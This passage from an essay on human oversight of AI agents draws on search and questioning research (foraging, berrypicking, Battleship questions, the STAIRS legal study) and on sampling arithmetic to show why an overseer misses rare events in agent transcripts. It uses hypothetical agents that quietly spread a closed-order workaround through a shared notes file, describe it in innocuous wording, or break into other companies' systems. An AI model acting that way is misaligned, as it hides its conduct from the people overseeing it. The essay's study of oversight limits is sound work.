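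The same applies to a serious event in a transcript that looks routine. In one review of agent records after the 2026 security incidents, 6 of 141,006 runs contained a serious event. If nothing about those six runs stood out and each run took ten minutes to read, an overseer would have to read an average of 23,501 runs per event, which would take about 3,900 hours, or two working years. An overseer who wants the most value per hour should read routine-looking runs only if finding one such event is worth more to her than everything else she could learn in that time.

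A bad enough event, such as agents breaking into another company's computers, could be worth that much. Under the theory, a searcher should weigh how bad a rare event would be against how rare it is, but Ruth can't do this for an event she has never thought of. Pirolli and Card say that the value of information depends on the task the searcher needs it for. Ruth understands her task as preventing double payments and delays. A note about closed orders has no value for that task, so she can read it, move on to something more useful, and still be searching optimally by her own measure.

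Pirolli found that as the scent of everything on the screen grew stronger, people needed a stronger scent before they would open a cluster. He describes the resulting information diet as "richer but narrower". So a good assistant that gives Ruth many useful answers about cost and delay may also make her less willing to look at anything unpromising.

### Searches in which the question changes

Ruth has had a fixed goal so far, but many searchers don't have one. In a 2006 article, the information scientist Gary Marchionini distinguished looking up a fact from learning about a subject and investigating it, and called the last two exploratory search. Ryen White and Resa Roth developed the idea in a 2009 book, describing people who explore because they don't know the subject, don't know how to reach their goal, or aren't sure what the goal is. These people learn what to ask by searching. On the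 hopeful view of follow-up questions, Ruth will do the same.

Around 1980, Nicholas Belkin had described the starting point of such searches as an "anomalous state of knowledge". A person notices that something is missing from or wrong with their understanding of a situation, but can't say what information would fix it. Belkin concluded that a search system shouldn't demand a precise request from someone who can't make one. AI assistants largely avoid this problem. Ruth can type, "Something about last week's invoices looks odd to me, and I don't know what", and get a sensible reply. But Belkin's theory begins with a person who has noticed an anomaly, and there was no visible anomaly in the closed orders for Ruth to notice.

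In *The design of browsing and berrypicking techniques for the online search interface*, Bates (1989) argues that in real searches each new piece of information can change the question. People collect what they need a little at a time from many places, as if they were picking berries, and no single set of results contains all of it. Research on search systems had long assumed that a person has one need, expresses it in a query and receives one set of results. Even systems that let users improve the query assumed that the need behind it stayed the same.

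Bates also lists ways of searching that don't depend on finding the right words. A scholar can follow the footnotes of a useful article, scan the books shelved next to a useful one, or read straight through the back volumes of a central journal. She points out that a searcher who follows footnotes doesn't have to describe the subject at all. She cites a survey of social scientists in which more than 87% said they seldom or never found their articles through abstracting journals, which sort articles by subject. They relied far more on footnotes.

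Ruth could do the same with agents' records. She could open the transcript behind an invoice that the assistant cited, read what the same agent did next, or look through every file it wrote that day. Any of these might lead her to the closed orders without her asking about them. A chat window encourages her to ask questions, the one method that requires her to name the subject, so the links in its answers are useful both for checking those answers and for reaching records she did not ask about.

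Berrypicking supports the hopeful view only if Ruth begins somewhere that connects to the closed orders and each step contains a cue that leads to the next. Suppose the assistant's answer must cite a suitable invoice, and Ruth must then notice the old order number, ask about it, and follow the reply to the shared notes. If each of these four steps has a 70% chance of success, she reaches the notes 24% of the time. If she starts from three unrelated topics with the same odds, she has a 56% chance of reaching the notes from at least one. An overseer with varied interests therefore does better than one who asks many questions about a single worry.

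Ruth must also be willing to follow a lead before it proves useful. An old order number has no obvious connection to double payments, so under the foraging rule she would go back to questions that yield more. To follow it up, she has to value surprise for its own sake or have time to spare. If an assistant makes every question quick and productive, she gives up more by taking such a detour.

It is uncertain how far these older models apply to AI assistants. Bates drew mainly on studies of academics who used printed sources. Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, analysed 1,193 conversations between people and AI systems and concluded that the exploratory search and berrypicking models were not designed to capture such continuous dialogue. The assistant can also change the direction of the search. It might mention the old order number in passing, and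 Ruth would then see it without a link or a detour.

### Looking without a question

Ruth can avoid having to choose a question by reading transcripts at random. Every transcript then has the same chance of being selected, whether or not it has any scent.

Finding rare events by random sampling takes a lot of reading. With six serious runs among 141,006, a random sample of n runs misses all six with a probability of about (1 − n/141,006)⁶. A sample of 1,000 runs has only about a 4% chance of including a serious run. For a 95% chance, an overseer would have to read about 55,000 runs, or 39% of the total.

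| Runs read at random | Chance of including at least one of the six | Chance of including all six |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | almost 0% |
| 10,000 | 36% | almost 0% |
| 55,000 | 95% | 0.4% |
| 70,503 (half) | 98% | 1.6% |
| 139,800 | almost 100% | 95% |

One serious run may be enough to alert an overseer, who can then search for others like it. If the six runs have nothing in common, she has to find each one separately, which means reading nearly everything. At ten minutes a run, even 55,000 runs would take more than 9,000 hours. An AI model could read them all, but someone would have to tell it what counts as serious or trust it to judge.

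Many serious runs can also go undetected even when a sample contains none. If Ruth reads 1,000 of the 141,006 runs, chosen at random, and finds nothing serious, she can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 420 of the total are serious.

Random reading works much better for practices that have spread. If 300 of Ruth's 3,000 agents use closed orders, a random sample of 30 agents will include at least one of them about 96% of the time. Ruth could find the practice in an afternoon of random reading after missing it in weeks of questions about double payments, provided she notices it. These figures all assume that the reader recognises every serious event. If an overseer reads 55,000 runs but recognises a serious event only half the time, her chance of finding at least one of the six falls from 95% to about 73%.

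Random reading can also help Ruth estimate how much she has yet to see. I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, building on an idea Alan Turing had during their wartime codebreaking work. Suppose Ruth's staff read transcripts at random and record 200 unusual events, which they sort into 30 kinds, 12 of which turn up only once. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen once by the number of events, which gives 12/200, or 6%.

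The reason is that an event removed at random from the 200 can stand in for the next one Ruth's staff will find. Its kind is missing from the other 199 only if it was the only event of its kind, which is true of 12 of the 200.

This gives the chance of meeting something new, but not the number of kinds still unseen, since many very rare kinds can share a small probability. In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao showed how to estimate a minimum for that number by dividing the square of the number of kinds seen once by twice the number of kinds seen twice. If six kinds turned up exactly twice, Ruth's staff should expect at least 12²/(2 × 6) = 12 unseen kinds.

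Both estimates depend on how people sort the same 200 events. One reviewer might combine the 12 single events into four broader kinds of three events each. No kind would then appear only once, and the estimated chance of meeting a new kind would fall to zero. Another reviewer might count each supplier's case as a separate kind. Nearly every event would then be the only one of its kind, and the estimate would approach 100%.

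Ruth's problem starts earlier, because her staff must first decide which events are unusual. If someone takes "matched invoice to existing order" for ordinary work, the closed orders never get onto the list. The 6% then covers only surprises that her staff would recognise. It also doesn't measure how serious the new kinds would be.

The estimate also assumes that the events are independent and that the system doesn't change. Agents that copy methods from a shared notes file violate both assumptions. On Monday a single agent may know the trick with closed orders, and by Friday hundreds may be using it, so a random sample of Monday's transcripts would probably include no sign of it.

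## Experiments on how people form questions

### Knowing enough to ask

Miyake and Norman (1978), in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough*, describe an experiment prompted by a research seminar on computer techniques. The seminar was intended for beginners, but they asked few questions, while more expert programmers asked many and came to dominate the discussion. Miyake and Norman suspected that people ask the most questions when they know a moderate amount, because beginners lack a framework for asking and experts have no gaps to fill.

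Sixty undergraduates who knew nothing about computers took part. Half of them first spent 25 to 50 minutes learning to print, delete and add lines with a simple text editor. All sixty then learned a different editor from a manual of 30 cards, each with one or two sentences, and said aloud every thought and question that came to mind. Half of the trained students and half of the untrained students used an easy version of the manual, which was in everyday language and began with examples. The rest used a hard version, which was for experienced readers and began with abstract concepts. The experimenter answered no questions, so that everyone had the same information.

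Because some people talk more than others, the researchers first had everyone read a deliberately obscure explanation of Owari, an African board game, and counted their questions. Each extra question about Owari was associated with about 1.7 extra questions about the editor, so they divided each person's number of editor questions by 1.7 times their number of Owari questions. The table shows the group averages. "Concepts" excludes repeated, rephrased and empty questions.

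| | Questions about Owari | Concepts asked about | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy manual, untrained | 4.7 | 15.1 | 2.1 |
| Easy manual, trained | 4.9 | 5.9 | 0.8 |
| Hard manual, untrained | 7.2 | 12.5 | 1.1 |
| Hard manual, trained | 5.5 | 15.3 | 1.8 |

Untrained students asked about far more concepts than trained ones when reading the easy manual, but about fewer when reading the hard one. Miyake and Norman conclude that not knowing something isn't enough to make a person ask about it. Untrained readers of the hard manual turned back to earlier cards about twice as often as untrained readers of the easy one. The researchers take this as a sign that the hard manual's readers were trying to understand and "simply did not know what they should ask".

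The result for the hard manual is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Scores varied widely within each group (the standard deviation was 7.6), so chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 12.5 and 15.3 about a third of the time with two groups of 15. The adjustment widens the gap because the untrained readers of the hard manual happened to ask the most about Owari. Some adjustment is fair, though. The researchers' regression line, 6.2 + 1.7 × (Owari questions), predicts 18.4 total questions about the editor for the untrained readers of the hard manual and 15.6 for the trained ones, but the untrained readers asked 16.2 and the trained ones asked 19.1. The effect is probably real, but people who knew nothing about computers still asked about a dozen concepts in 30 cards.

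Ruth has an advantage over these students because her assistant answers questions. A beginner who asks what an editor's "buffer" is and gets a good reply knows a little more by the next card. But Ruth is worse off in another way, because the students only had to form questions about concepts the manual showed them, whereas no card in her work mentions closed orders. She may resemble the trained readers of the easy manual, who asked about the fewest concepts. If the assistant describes the agents' work in terms she already knows, the account may seem complete to her.

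### Vague questions and specific ones

Later research mostly contradicted the idea that beginners ask fewer questions. *Student Questioning* (Van der Meij, 1994) reports that in nine out of ten studies, people asked more questions the less they knew. Knowledge seems to affect the kind of question people ask more than the number. In an experiment by the psychologist Flammer and his colleagues, people had to ask for all the information they thought they would need before making a chocolate mousse. Those who knew more about cooking asked more often about how to organise the task and what the result should be like.

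Beginners also find it hard to make a question specific. In *Question asking*, Van der Meij (1990) had fifth graders work out the meanings of words and let them ask a global question, a specific one or none. When pupils who knew little had to write their own questions instead of choosing from ready-made ones, they asked fewer specific questions and more global ones. In related studies, pupils with low verbal ability asked, for example, whether "imitate" had something to do with "doing something", a question that rules out almost no meanings. Some began a question but gave up when they could not finish it.

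Overseers who know least will therefore find it hardest to follow Splunk's advice to be specific about the symptom. A teacher who hears "I don't get this" can often see which word the pupil is stuck on. If Ruth asks how the invoices went last week, the assistant has no such clue. As an adult with professional knowledge, she should ask better questions about double payments than a fifth grader would. Her questions about how agents pass methods to one another may be more like the pupils' questions.

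How many questions someone asks is also a poor sign of how much they need to know. In a classroom experiment, van der Meij and two students gave pupils a lesson of problems they could already solve. Three days earlier, the pupils had got 95% of similar problems right. The researchers expected slightly fewer requests for information but observed almost twice as many. The best predictor of how much a pupil asked was how much that pupil asked in ordinary lessons. A company that counted its overseers' questions to show that they were paying attention might instead be measuring how much they habitually ask.

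Pupils keep many questions to themselves because they fear looking stupid or don't want to take up the teacher's time. The education researcher J. T. Dillon claimed that people never utter "fully 95 per cent" of the questions they have in mind, although he seems to have meant this as an estimate. A patient assistant should remove much of this reluctance, at least if Ruth's employer doesn't read her questions. Patience helps less when people don't notice what they don't know. Graesser and Person, who studied questions in tutoring, cite research showing that students have trouble identifying gaps in their own knowledge unless they already know a lot about the subject. Students overlook contradictions and don't notice when information they need for a solution is missing.

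People also tend to ask several questions about one subject before moving on to another. In a guessing game that van der Meij describes, children had to find the cause of a car accident by asking yes-or-no questions. They typically asked whether the driver had been careless or drunk before they considered other causes, such as a fault in the car. This is an orderly way to search, and in the game the children can eventually get to every cause, but Ruth's working day may end while she is still asking about double payments.

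### Producing a good question and recognising one

*Do People Ask Good Questions?* (Rothe, Lake and Gureckis, 2018) used a one-player version of the game Battleship to measure how useful questions are to the person asking. Counting questions or sorting them into types doesn't show this. In the game, three ships, each two to four tiles long, lie hidden on a grid of 36 tiles, which allows about 1.6 million arrangements. Forty people each saw 18 partly uncovered boards and typed one question about each. They could ask any question that could be answered with a single word, number or coordinate.

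The researchers scored each question by its expected information gain:

EIG(x) = Σ_d p(d) × [H_before − H_after(d)]

Here x is the question, d is a possible answer and p(d) is its probability. H is the player's uncertainty about the board, in bits, before the question and after the answer d. A yes-or-no question scores one bit if both answers are equally likely, and zero if the player already knows the answer.

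The participants produced 605 usable questions, many of them inventive. Four people asked for the position of the top left part of the purple ship, which could reveal the ship's location, direction and size at once. The researchers had not thought of that question. But few people asked the best questions, and on every board the most common level of quality was well below the highest that anyone reached. Almost half of the questions were about the size of ships. The quality of a question was only weakly related to how often people asked it, with an average correlation of 0.16.

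A second group of 45 people ranked six of the first group's questions for each board, without having to think of any themselves. Their average rankings had a correlation of 0.89 with the information scores. In a third experiment, 41 people received the answer to the question they ranked highest and could earn money by filling in the rest of the board. The correlation was 0.87. For the same six questions per board, how often the first group had asked a question had no clear relation to its quality (−0.04).

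People could therefore recognise good questions that they would seldom have produced. Rothe and colleagues suggest that people search through possible questions and stop at one that is good enough. The first group earned 20 cents for any valid question, however good, so they had little reason to keep searching. But the second group wasn't rewarded for good rankings either, and still ranked well. In a later paper, Rothe, Lake and Gureckis found that a similar model predicted people's judgments about which follow-up question to ask, so this skill seems to extend beyond a first question. Supplying the questions is an obvious remedy to test.

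How well people ask questions also depends on the task. In an earlier, simpler game, where adults identified a category by asking yes-or-no questions, their first question was close to the best possible. Battleship is harder but still much easier than overseeing agents, because the players knew that there were exactly three ships and what sizes they could be, so everything they didn't know was a known unknown. However, they had only one question per board, while Ruth can ask as many as she likes, which should help her improve on a mediocre first question about a subject she has thought of.

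It's less clear that Ruth would recognise a good question about a subject she has not thought of, because a question's score depends on what the asker already believes. Suppose someone offers her the question "Have agents reused closed orders?" and she thinks there is a 1% chance that they have. The expected gain is 0.08 bits, less than a tenth of what she would expect from a yes-or-no question whose answers seem equally likely to her. She could therefore rank the question she most needs near the bottom of the list without contradicting any of her beliefs.

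Fortunately, people also care about how useful an answer will be. Rothe and colleagues scored questions by how many tiles the answer would help a player to colour correctly, and this measure predicted the choices of 36 of the 45 people in the second experiment better than information gain did. So Ruth might ask a question even if a "yes" is unlikely, provided she sees that a "yes" would have serious consequences. Whoever writes the list of questions could help by saying why each one matters.

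### Asking where one expects a yes

Once Ruth has a theory, it affects which cases she asks about. The psychologist Peter Wason showed this effect in 1960 with a game that Klayman and Ha (1987) analyse in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. Participants learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule, and try to find the rule by proposing other sets of three. A typical participant guesses "numbers that increase by two", proposes 6, 8, 10, is told that it fits, and grows confident after a few more such sets. The actual rule is any three increasing numbers. Every set that fits the guess also fits the rule, so the participant could keep proposing such sets forever without finding the mistake. Proposing 2, 4, 7 would reveal it.

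Ruth could make the same mistake with an assistant that answers every question she asks. She suspects that the agents pay foreign-currency invoices late, asks about those invoices, and learns that nearly all of them were late. She asks about another week and gets the same answer. In fact the agents pay nearly all invoices late, which she would have learned by asking about the ones in her own currency.

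Klayman and Ha call this habit the positive test strategy, and they argue that it often works well. Suppose the agents paid 200 of 10,000 invoices twice, and Ruth believes that the double payments go to new suppliers, who sent 200 of the invoices. She is mostly wrong, since only 50 of the double payments went to new suppliers. If she checks an invoice from a new supplier, there is a 75% chance that the agents paid it only once, which would contradict her theory. If she checks one from an established supplier, the chance of finding a double payment, which would also contradict her theory, is 150 in 9,800, or 1.5%. She is therefore 49 times as likely to discover her mistake by checking an invoice she expects was paid twice.

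In general, if a theory covers about as many cases as actually have the property, this ratio is (1 − p) / p, where p is the share of all cases that have it. The ratio is above one whenever p is below half. Wason's game was misleading because his rule was so much broader than the guess people naturally made. Overseers usually investigate rare events, so the strategy will often be a good way for them to test a theory.

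The two checks reveal different mistakes, however. Checking new suppliers shows Ruth the invoices that her theory wrongly includes, but not the 150 double payments that it leaves out. Klayman and Ha point out that where to look should depend on how harmful each mistake is. A personnel director who worries most about hiring someone incompetent should check the people who seemed suitable. With a dangerous infectious disease, missing a real case is worse than a false alarm, so a doctor should look for cases among people who seemed healthy. Overseers are usually closer to the doctor's position.

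Their analysis also suggests a better way for Ruth to find the missed cases than checking established suppliers one by one. She can start with invoices she knows were paid twice and ask who sent them. Three quarters of those invoices will contradict her theory. An assistant can do this across all the records in one answer, so the bias is easier to correct than it was for Wason's participants. But this method requires some known cases, and she has none of agents using closed orders.

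How people label cases also affects how they test them. Ryan Tweney and his colleagues changed Wason's game so that every set of numbers was either a "DAX" or a "MED" instead of a yes or a no. People then treated each label as a category with its own rule, tested both, and solved the problem much more often. Ruth could similarly ask what the late invoices have in common and then what the punctual ones have in common. Klayman and Ha add that people test more widely when they have enough chances to test and no pressure to decide quickly. An AI assistant gives Ruth those chances, but her workload may still press her to decide quickly. A theory may also affect what people notice in data they already have, as well as which cases they ask about.

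### Believing one already understands

People have little reason to ask about something they think they understand. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had people rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets. After writing a step-by-step explanation of how a device worked, participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, such as facts or the plots of films.

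Overseers probably have the same weakness, since Ruth can name every stage an invoice passes through without being able to explain any of them. Her assistant may not correct this, because a clear answer can make her feel that she could have explained the matter herself. But she could use the second half of the experiment by writing down how an agent gets from an invoice to a payment. At the step where the agent enters the order number, she may realise that she doesn't know what it does when there is none. Asking about that step would lead her directly to the closed orders.

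Van der Meij's study of fifth graders provides some support for this. Pupils asked many more questions if they first had to give a provisional answer. He suggests that answering first makes pupils more committed to the task and more alert to what they don't know, and makes asking less socially awkward. But both methods work on subjects the person is already thinking about. If Ruth had written an account of how agents get their work done, she could easily have left out the notes file, and nothing in the exercise would have made her notice.

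### Asking someone better informed whether there is more

In all these experiments, the person asking had to choose the subject. Doctors face a different task when they try to learn everything a patient wants to discuss. According to *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, a review of research on medical visits, patients bring an average of about three concerns to a primary care visit, but an opening question such as "What can I do for you today?" often brings out only one. The doctor is in Ruth's position, because the patient knows what else there is to talk about.

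Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007), in *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, tested two ways for doctors to ask patients about further concerns. Twenty family doctors in Los Angeles County and a town in Pennsylvania took part, with 224 patients who had come about an acute problem. Before the visit, each patient listed their concerns on a form. Each doctor saw four patients as usual, then was randomly assigned one of two questions to ask the rest, about seven per doctor. Half of the doctors asked, "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" The other half asked the same question with "something" in place of "anything". Video recordings showed which of the listed concerns came up.

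In visits without an added question, 37% of patients with more than one concern left with at least one unaddressed. Asking "something else" eliminated 78% of these unmet concerns, which would reduce the 37% to about 8%. The effect of asking "anything else" was not significantly different from that of adding no question (p = 0.122). Among patients who had written down more than one concern, 90% said yes to "something else" but only 53% said yes to "anything else". Neither question made visits longer.

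According to UCLA (2007), where Heritage taught, the researchers think the word "any" nudges people towards "no" because English speakers tend to use it in negative contexts. The trial was small, and "anything else" may have helped a little. The comparison visits all came before the doctors began asking the new questions. Still, the gap between 90% and 53% is large for a change of one word.

It's uncertain whether the wording would matter to an AI assistant. Language models learn from human writing, so they might pick up the same association, but the trial can't show whether they do. If they do, "something else" might also have a drawback, because an assistant, unlike a patient, always has another trivial fact to report.

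A larger difference is that the patients had written down their concerns shortly before the doctor asked, so they had them in mind. An assistant has no such list unless it has already examined the records and decided what deserves attention. Heritage and colleagues also counted unlisted concerns that came up in the visit, and neither question produced more of these. The better wording helped patients mention what they already considered worth mentioning. It would probably not get an assistant to mention the closed orders if it had accepted the agents' description of them as routine.

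## Experiments on how much searchers miss

### Lawyers who believed they had three quarters

A patient who says yes to "something else" can name what is left to discuss, but someone searching a large store of records has to guess how much they haven't seen. The best-known test of how well people guess used documents from a lawsuit. In the late 1970s the City of San Francisco was suing the engineering contractors who had built the region's BART railway, in a case worth $237 million. One defendant had put just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages on paper, into STAIRS, an IBM program that retrieved every document containing the words a user typed. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) used this collection to measure how much its searchers missed.

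The experiment measured recall, the share of all relevant documents that a search finds, and precision, the share of the documents it finds that are relevant. The two lawyers who led the defence said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents, including every one they considered vital. They wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned these into queries. The lawyer who had made the request marked each document found as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask the paralegal to search again any number of times. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found enough.

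Measuring recall meant finding relevant documents that nobody had retrieved. A request typically had 100 to 200 relevant documents among the 40,000, so random samples of the whole collection turned up none. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) explains how the researchers chose better places to look. Suppose a successful query required four words to appear in the same document. The researchers took the documents that contained only three of the words, then only two, then only one. This gives 14 groups, which don't overlap and contain nothing the lawyer had already seen. The researchers also added synonyms. They drew random samples from the groups and sent them to the lawyers, who didn't know they weren't ordinary search results. If a lawyer had found 40 relevant documents and the samples implied another 160, recall was 40 out of 200, or 20%.

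Average recall over the 40 requests they measured was in fact 20%. Only one request reached the lawyers' target of 75%, and the lowest recall was 2.8%. True recall was probably lower than these figures, because the measurements left out relevant documents outside the groups. *Full Text Retrieval* (Blair, 1986) reports that the searches did better on the most important documents but fell well short of what the lawyers had asked for.

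| Documents counted as relevant | Recall the lawyers wanted | Recall measured | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital, satisfactory or marginal | 75% | 20% | 79% |
| Vital or satisfactory | no figure given | 25% | 57% |
| Vital only | 100% | 48% | 18% |

The 48% leaves out 13 requests for which neither the lawyers nor the researchers found any vital document. If each of those requests had at least one vital document that everybody missed, the figure would fall to 33%.

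### Why the lawyers could not tell

If 200 documents were relevant, a lawyer with average results would receive about 50 documents, 40 of them relevant. Nothing in those 50 would point to the other 160. In 1960 the information scientist Don Swanson had called it the "fallacy of abundance" when people find so much on a subject that they suppose little remains hidden.

Blair found that the lawyers' behavior didn't fit the explanation that they simply mistook precision for recall, assuming that a search with so few useless documents must be nearly complete. They asked for more searching on some requests whose first results were entirely relevant, and said they were satisfied with others after precision had dropped sharply.

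Their knowledge of the case did not keep them from missing documents either. They had worked on it from the beginning, but nobody can remember 350,000 pages. They were very good at recognising a useful document, but only if the search had found it. When the researchers sent them the same documents again weeks later, they gave almost the same ratings and never changed their minds about whether a document was relevant at all.

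Ruth is in a similar position when she asks a sensible question and gets a long, accurate, well-sourced answer. The lawyers had asked about the right subjects, so the documents they missed were not strictly unknown unknowns. But they believed they had three quarters of the documents, so they had no reason to ask again and never saw any surprises the missing four fifths might have contained.

### The words they did not think of

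Blair and Maron traced the low recall mainly to vocabulary. The lawyers wanted everything about a certain accident, and the paralegals searched for "accident" together with the relevant names. People who criticised what had happened called it an accident, but those who were involved, and perhaps at fault, tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting began with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. Some documents covered only the technical cause, and others were written before the accident.

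Another search, for "steel quantity", missed documents that counted girders, beams and frames. Searches also missed documents with misspellings such as "guage". For one request the searchers had used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more that led to relevant documents. For another, which had four original terms, they found 44 more.

The size of the collection made the problem worse. A single common word could bring up more than 10,000 documents, so searchers added words to get a readable number, sometimes requiring four or five at once. Each added word also excluded relevant documents. If a searcher has a 70% chance of thinking of each word, and 70% of the relevant documents contain it, a query that requires five words will find on average 0.7¹⁰ of the relevant documents, or less than 3%. This overstates the problem, because it treats the words as independent and describes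 a single query, while the lawyers combined the results of many. But it shows why a list short enough to read may leave out many relevant documents.

### Objections to the study

The STAIRS study is relevant to overseers because it shows how hard it is to find the right search words, whether the program or its users are to blame. The question of blame does matter to someone buying software. One can object that STAIRS did exactly what people typed, so the study measured bad queries rather than a bad program. Blair and Maron reply that a company that sells a combination lock without the combination can't blame the buyer for failing to open it.

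The computer scientist Gerard Salton thought the result was ordinary. In *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (Salton, 1986), he compared it with Medlars, a medical search service with over 700,000 documents that human indexers had labelled by subject. When its users searched narrowly, recall was 19% and precision 80%, almost the same as for STAIRS. When they searched broadly, recall rose to 89%, but precision fell to 20% and users had to read 500 to 600 documents per request. On this view, the lawyers' low recall reflected a familiar trade-off with precision, and they could have raised it by reading more. Salton also pointed out that Blair and Maron had tested no other system on the same documents, so they had no basis for saying that manual indexing would have done better.

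His criticism of their comparison is fair, but the 89% is less reliable than it looks. Blair cites Swanson's argument that the Medlars evaluation used a biased method to estimate recall. The trade-off also doesn't explain why two experienced lawyers misjudged their own recall so badly. A searcher who thinks she has already found 75% of what's relevant sees no need to read 500 documents.

Carol Tenopir's 1985 study seemed to contradict Blair and Maron more directly, because searching the full text of *Harvard Business Review* articles gave high recall. Blair notes that she had fewer than 1,000 documents and counted as relevant only those found by at least one of her four kinds of search, so relevant documents that all four missed did not lower her recall figure. An overseer would make the same mistake if she asked an assistant a question in four ways and treated the combined answers as complete.

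Blair and Maron's study covers only two lawyers and one lawsuit, and its collection included slang, personal letters and minutes, which are harder to search than scientific articles. Few people have repeated it at that scale, since it took six months and cost almost half a million dollars. Blair reports that a later study by Dabney found similarly poor results in searches of published court decisions, where the language is more uniform.

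### What later legal searches achieved

Lawyers now have much better tools. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, analysed a 2009 exercise run by TREC, an annual test of search methods organised by the US standards agency. Teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the failed energy company, for documents that answered set requests. The two teams examined in the paper used software to choose which documents people should read. In each of their five searches, people read between 0.5% and 4.1% of the collection. Average recall was 77% and average precision 85%. Grossman and Cormack conclude that these results were better than those of people who read documents one by one. Cormack had taken part in the exercise, though the organisers' reviewers judged which documents were relevant.

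A 77% recall in this exercise is close to what the San Francisco lawyers thought they had achieved. Grossman and Cormack mention another experiment in which searchers were also overconfident. They believed they had found between 51% and 60% of the relevant documents, but their average recall was 7%.

Newer methods depend much less on the searcher's vocabulary. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a procedure that begins with a short query, a description of the topic or a single relevant document. The software proposes documents, a person marks each as relevant or not, and the software uses those marks to choose the next batch. This continues until the person has seen substantially all the relevant documents. The person still has to recognise useful documents, which the San Francisco lawyers did well,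 but no longer has to guess the words in them.

People may not improve a search by steering it. *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) reports that in the 2016 TREC exercise a fully automatic method scored 0.71 on a measure that combines recall and precision, while two efforts in which people helped select documents scored 0.67 and 0.51. The paper also examines whether something else explains the difference, so the gap is weak evidence that people made the results worse.

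For Ruth, this is very good news about known unknowns. If she has one invoice with a closed order number, a system of this kind could probably lead her to most of the others. But she has to start with a request or an example. The Enron exercise had seven requests, on subjects ranging from a type of commodity deal to fantasy football. Its organisers measured recall separately for each, so the results could not reveal a subject that nobody had written a request for.

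### How rarely two people choose the same word

The vocabulary trouble in the lawsuit also occurs outside law. For their 1987 paper, *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and Gomez studied the words people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas, including main-course recipes. In every area, two people chose the same word for an object less than 20% of the time. In the paper's simulations, a system that recognised only its designer's favourite word for each thing would fail 80% to 90% of the time in many common situations. Letting it accept as many alternative words as people actually use improved success several-fold.

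These figures help explain why Swanson's fallacy is so persuasive. Suppose 300 agents have used closed orders and each describes it in its own words. If Ruth searches for the word she would use, and a fifth of the agents use it too, she gets 60 results. That looks thorough, but it misses 240 agents. Agents may vary their wording less than people do, because many run on the same model and copy phrases from the same notes file. Ruth's word might then match nearly all of the 300 or none of them. Finding none is more dangerous, since it looks like evidence that nothing happened.

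Language models remove much of this problem. An assistant can connect "accident" with "incident", which STAIRS could do only if someone had listed the two words as synonyms. It can also recognize misspelled words and work out that a list of girders and beams is about quantities of steel. If it has the earlier messages, it can often tell what "the subject of your last letter" refers to.

Better word matching doesn't solve the problem of people disagreeing about what kind of thing happened. The people who wrote "unfortunate situation" chose words that played the accident down, and a reader who knew only their letters might not have realised there had been one. The agents' phrase "matched invoice to existing order" hides the use of closed orders in the same way. Better word matching also doesn't help with the searcher's choice of subject, or with opinions that slip into a question without the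 searcher noticing.

### Questions that already lean one way

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, tested how such opinions affect what people learn. They ran 21 studies, 14 of them preregistered, with 9,906 participants. They argue that people's beliefs influence their search terms, and that search engines and AI assistants then return the results most relevant to those terms. These results tend to fit the belief, so people change their minds less than they would have after a broader search.

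Suppose Ruth thinks that agents pay too slowly and asks what is causing the late payments. A good assistant lists the causes. Someone who thinks the agents are doing well might ask what has made payments faster and get an equally accurate list of improvements. Each ends up with more evidence for what they already thought. Klayman and Ha described a similar habit of testing a theory on the cases it says will fit, but people can ask one-sided questions with even less of a theory in mind. PsyPost's *Scientists show how you're unknowingly sealing yourself in an information bubble* reports that the effect appears even when people aren't trying to confirm their views. One of the studies found that it also affects choices with real consequences.

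Leung and Urminsky also compared remedies. In two studies, they prompted people to correct for the narrowness of their own searches, which did little. In two others, they gave people a search engine and an AI chatbot they had built to return broader results, and people became more willing to update their beliefs. A company that wants its overseers to learn more should therefore probably work on how the assistant answers rather than remind people to keep an open mind, since Ruth could not easily correct for a slant she had not noticed in her own question.

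The studies measured whether people revised an opinion on a topic they were already searching, so they don't show that a broader answer brings in a topic nobody raised. A broader answer to Ruth's question would tell her about punctual payments as well as late ones, which could correct a mistaken belief about speed, but it might not mention order numbers. Broader results can also expose people to more inaccurate content, and Leung told Biz New Orleans, for its article *Tulane Study Reveals Online Searches Reinforce Bias*, that researchers still need to learn when this would happen.

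### Chat assistants compared with web search

A page of links makes people choose among sources, and even a bad query may show them an unexpected headline. A chat assistant gives one written answer instead, which could make searches narrower.

In two experiments published in 2024, Nikhil Sharma and his colleagues had people look into controversial issues with either a conventional search engine or an assistant based on a language model. Those who used the assistant asked more questions that favoured the view they already held, possibly because people write to an assistant in full sentences, which leave more room for an opinion than two or three keywords do. The bias grew when the researchers gave the assistant an opinion that matched the user's. Assistants have improved a lot since then, but a better model doesn't stop a user from asking a slanted question.

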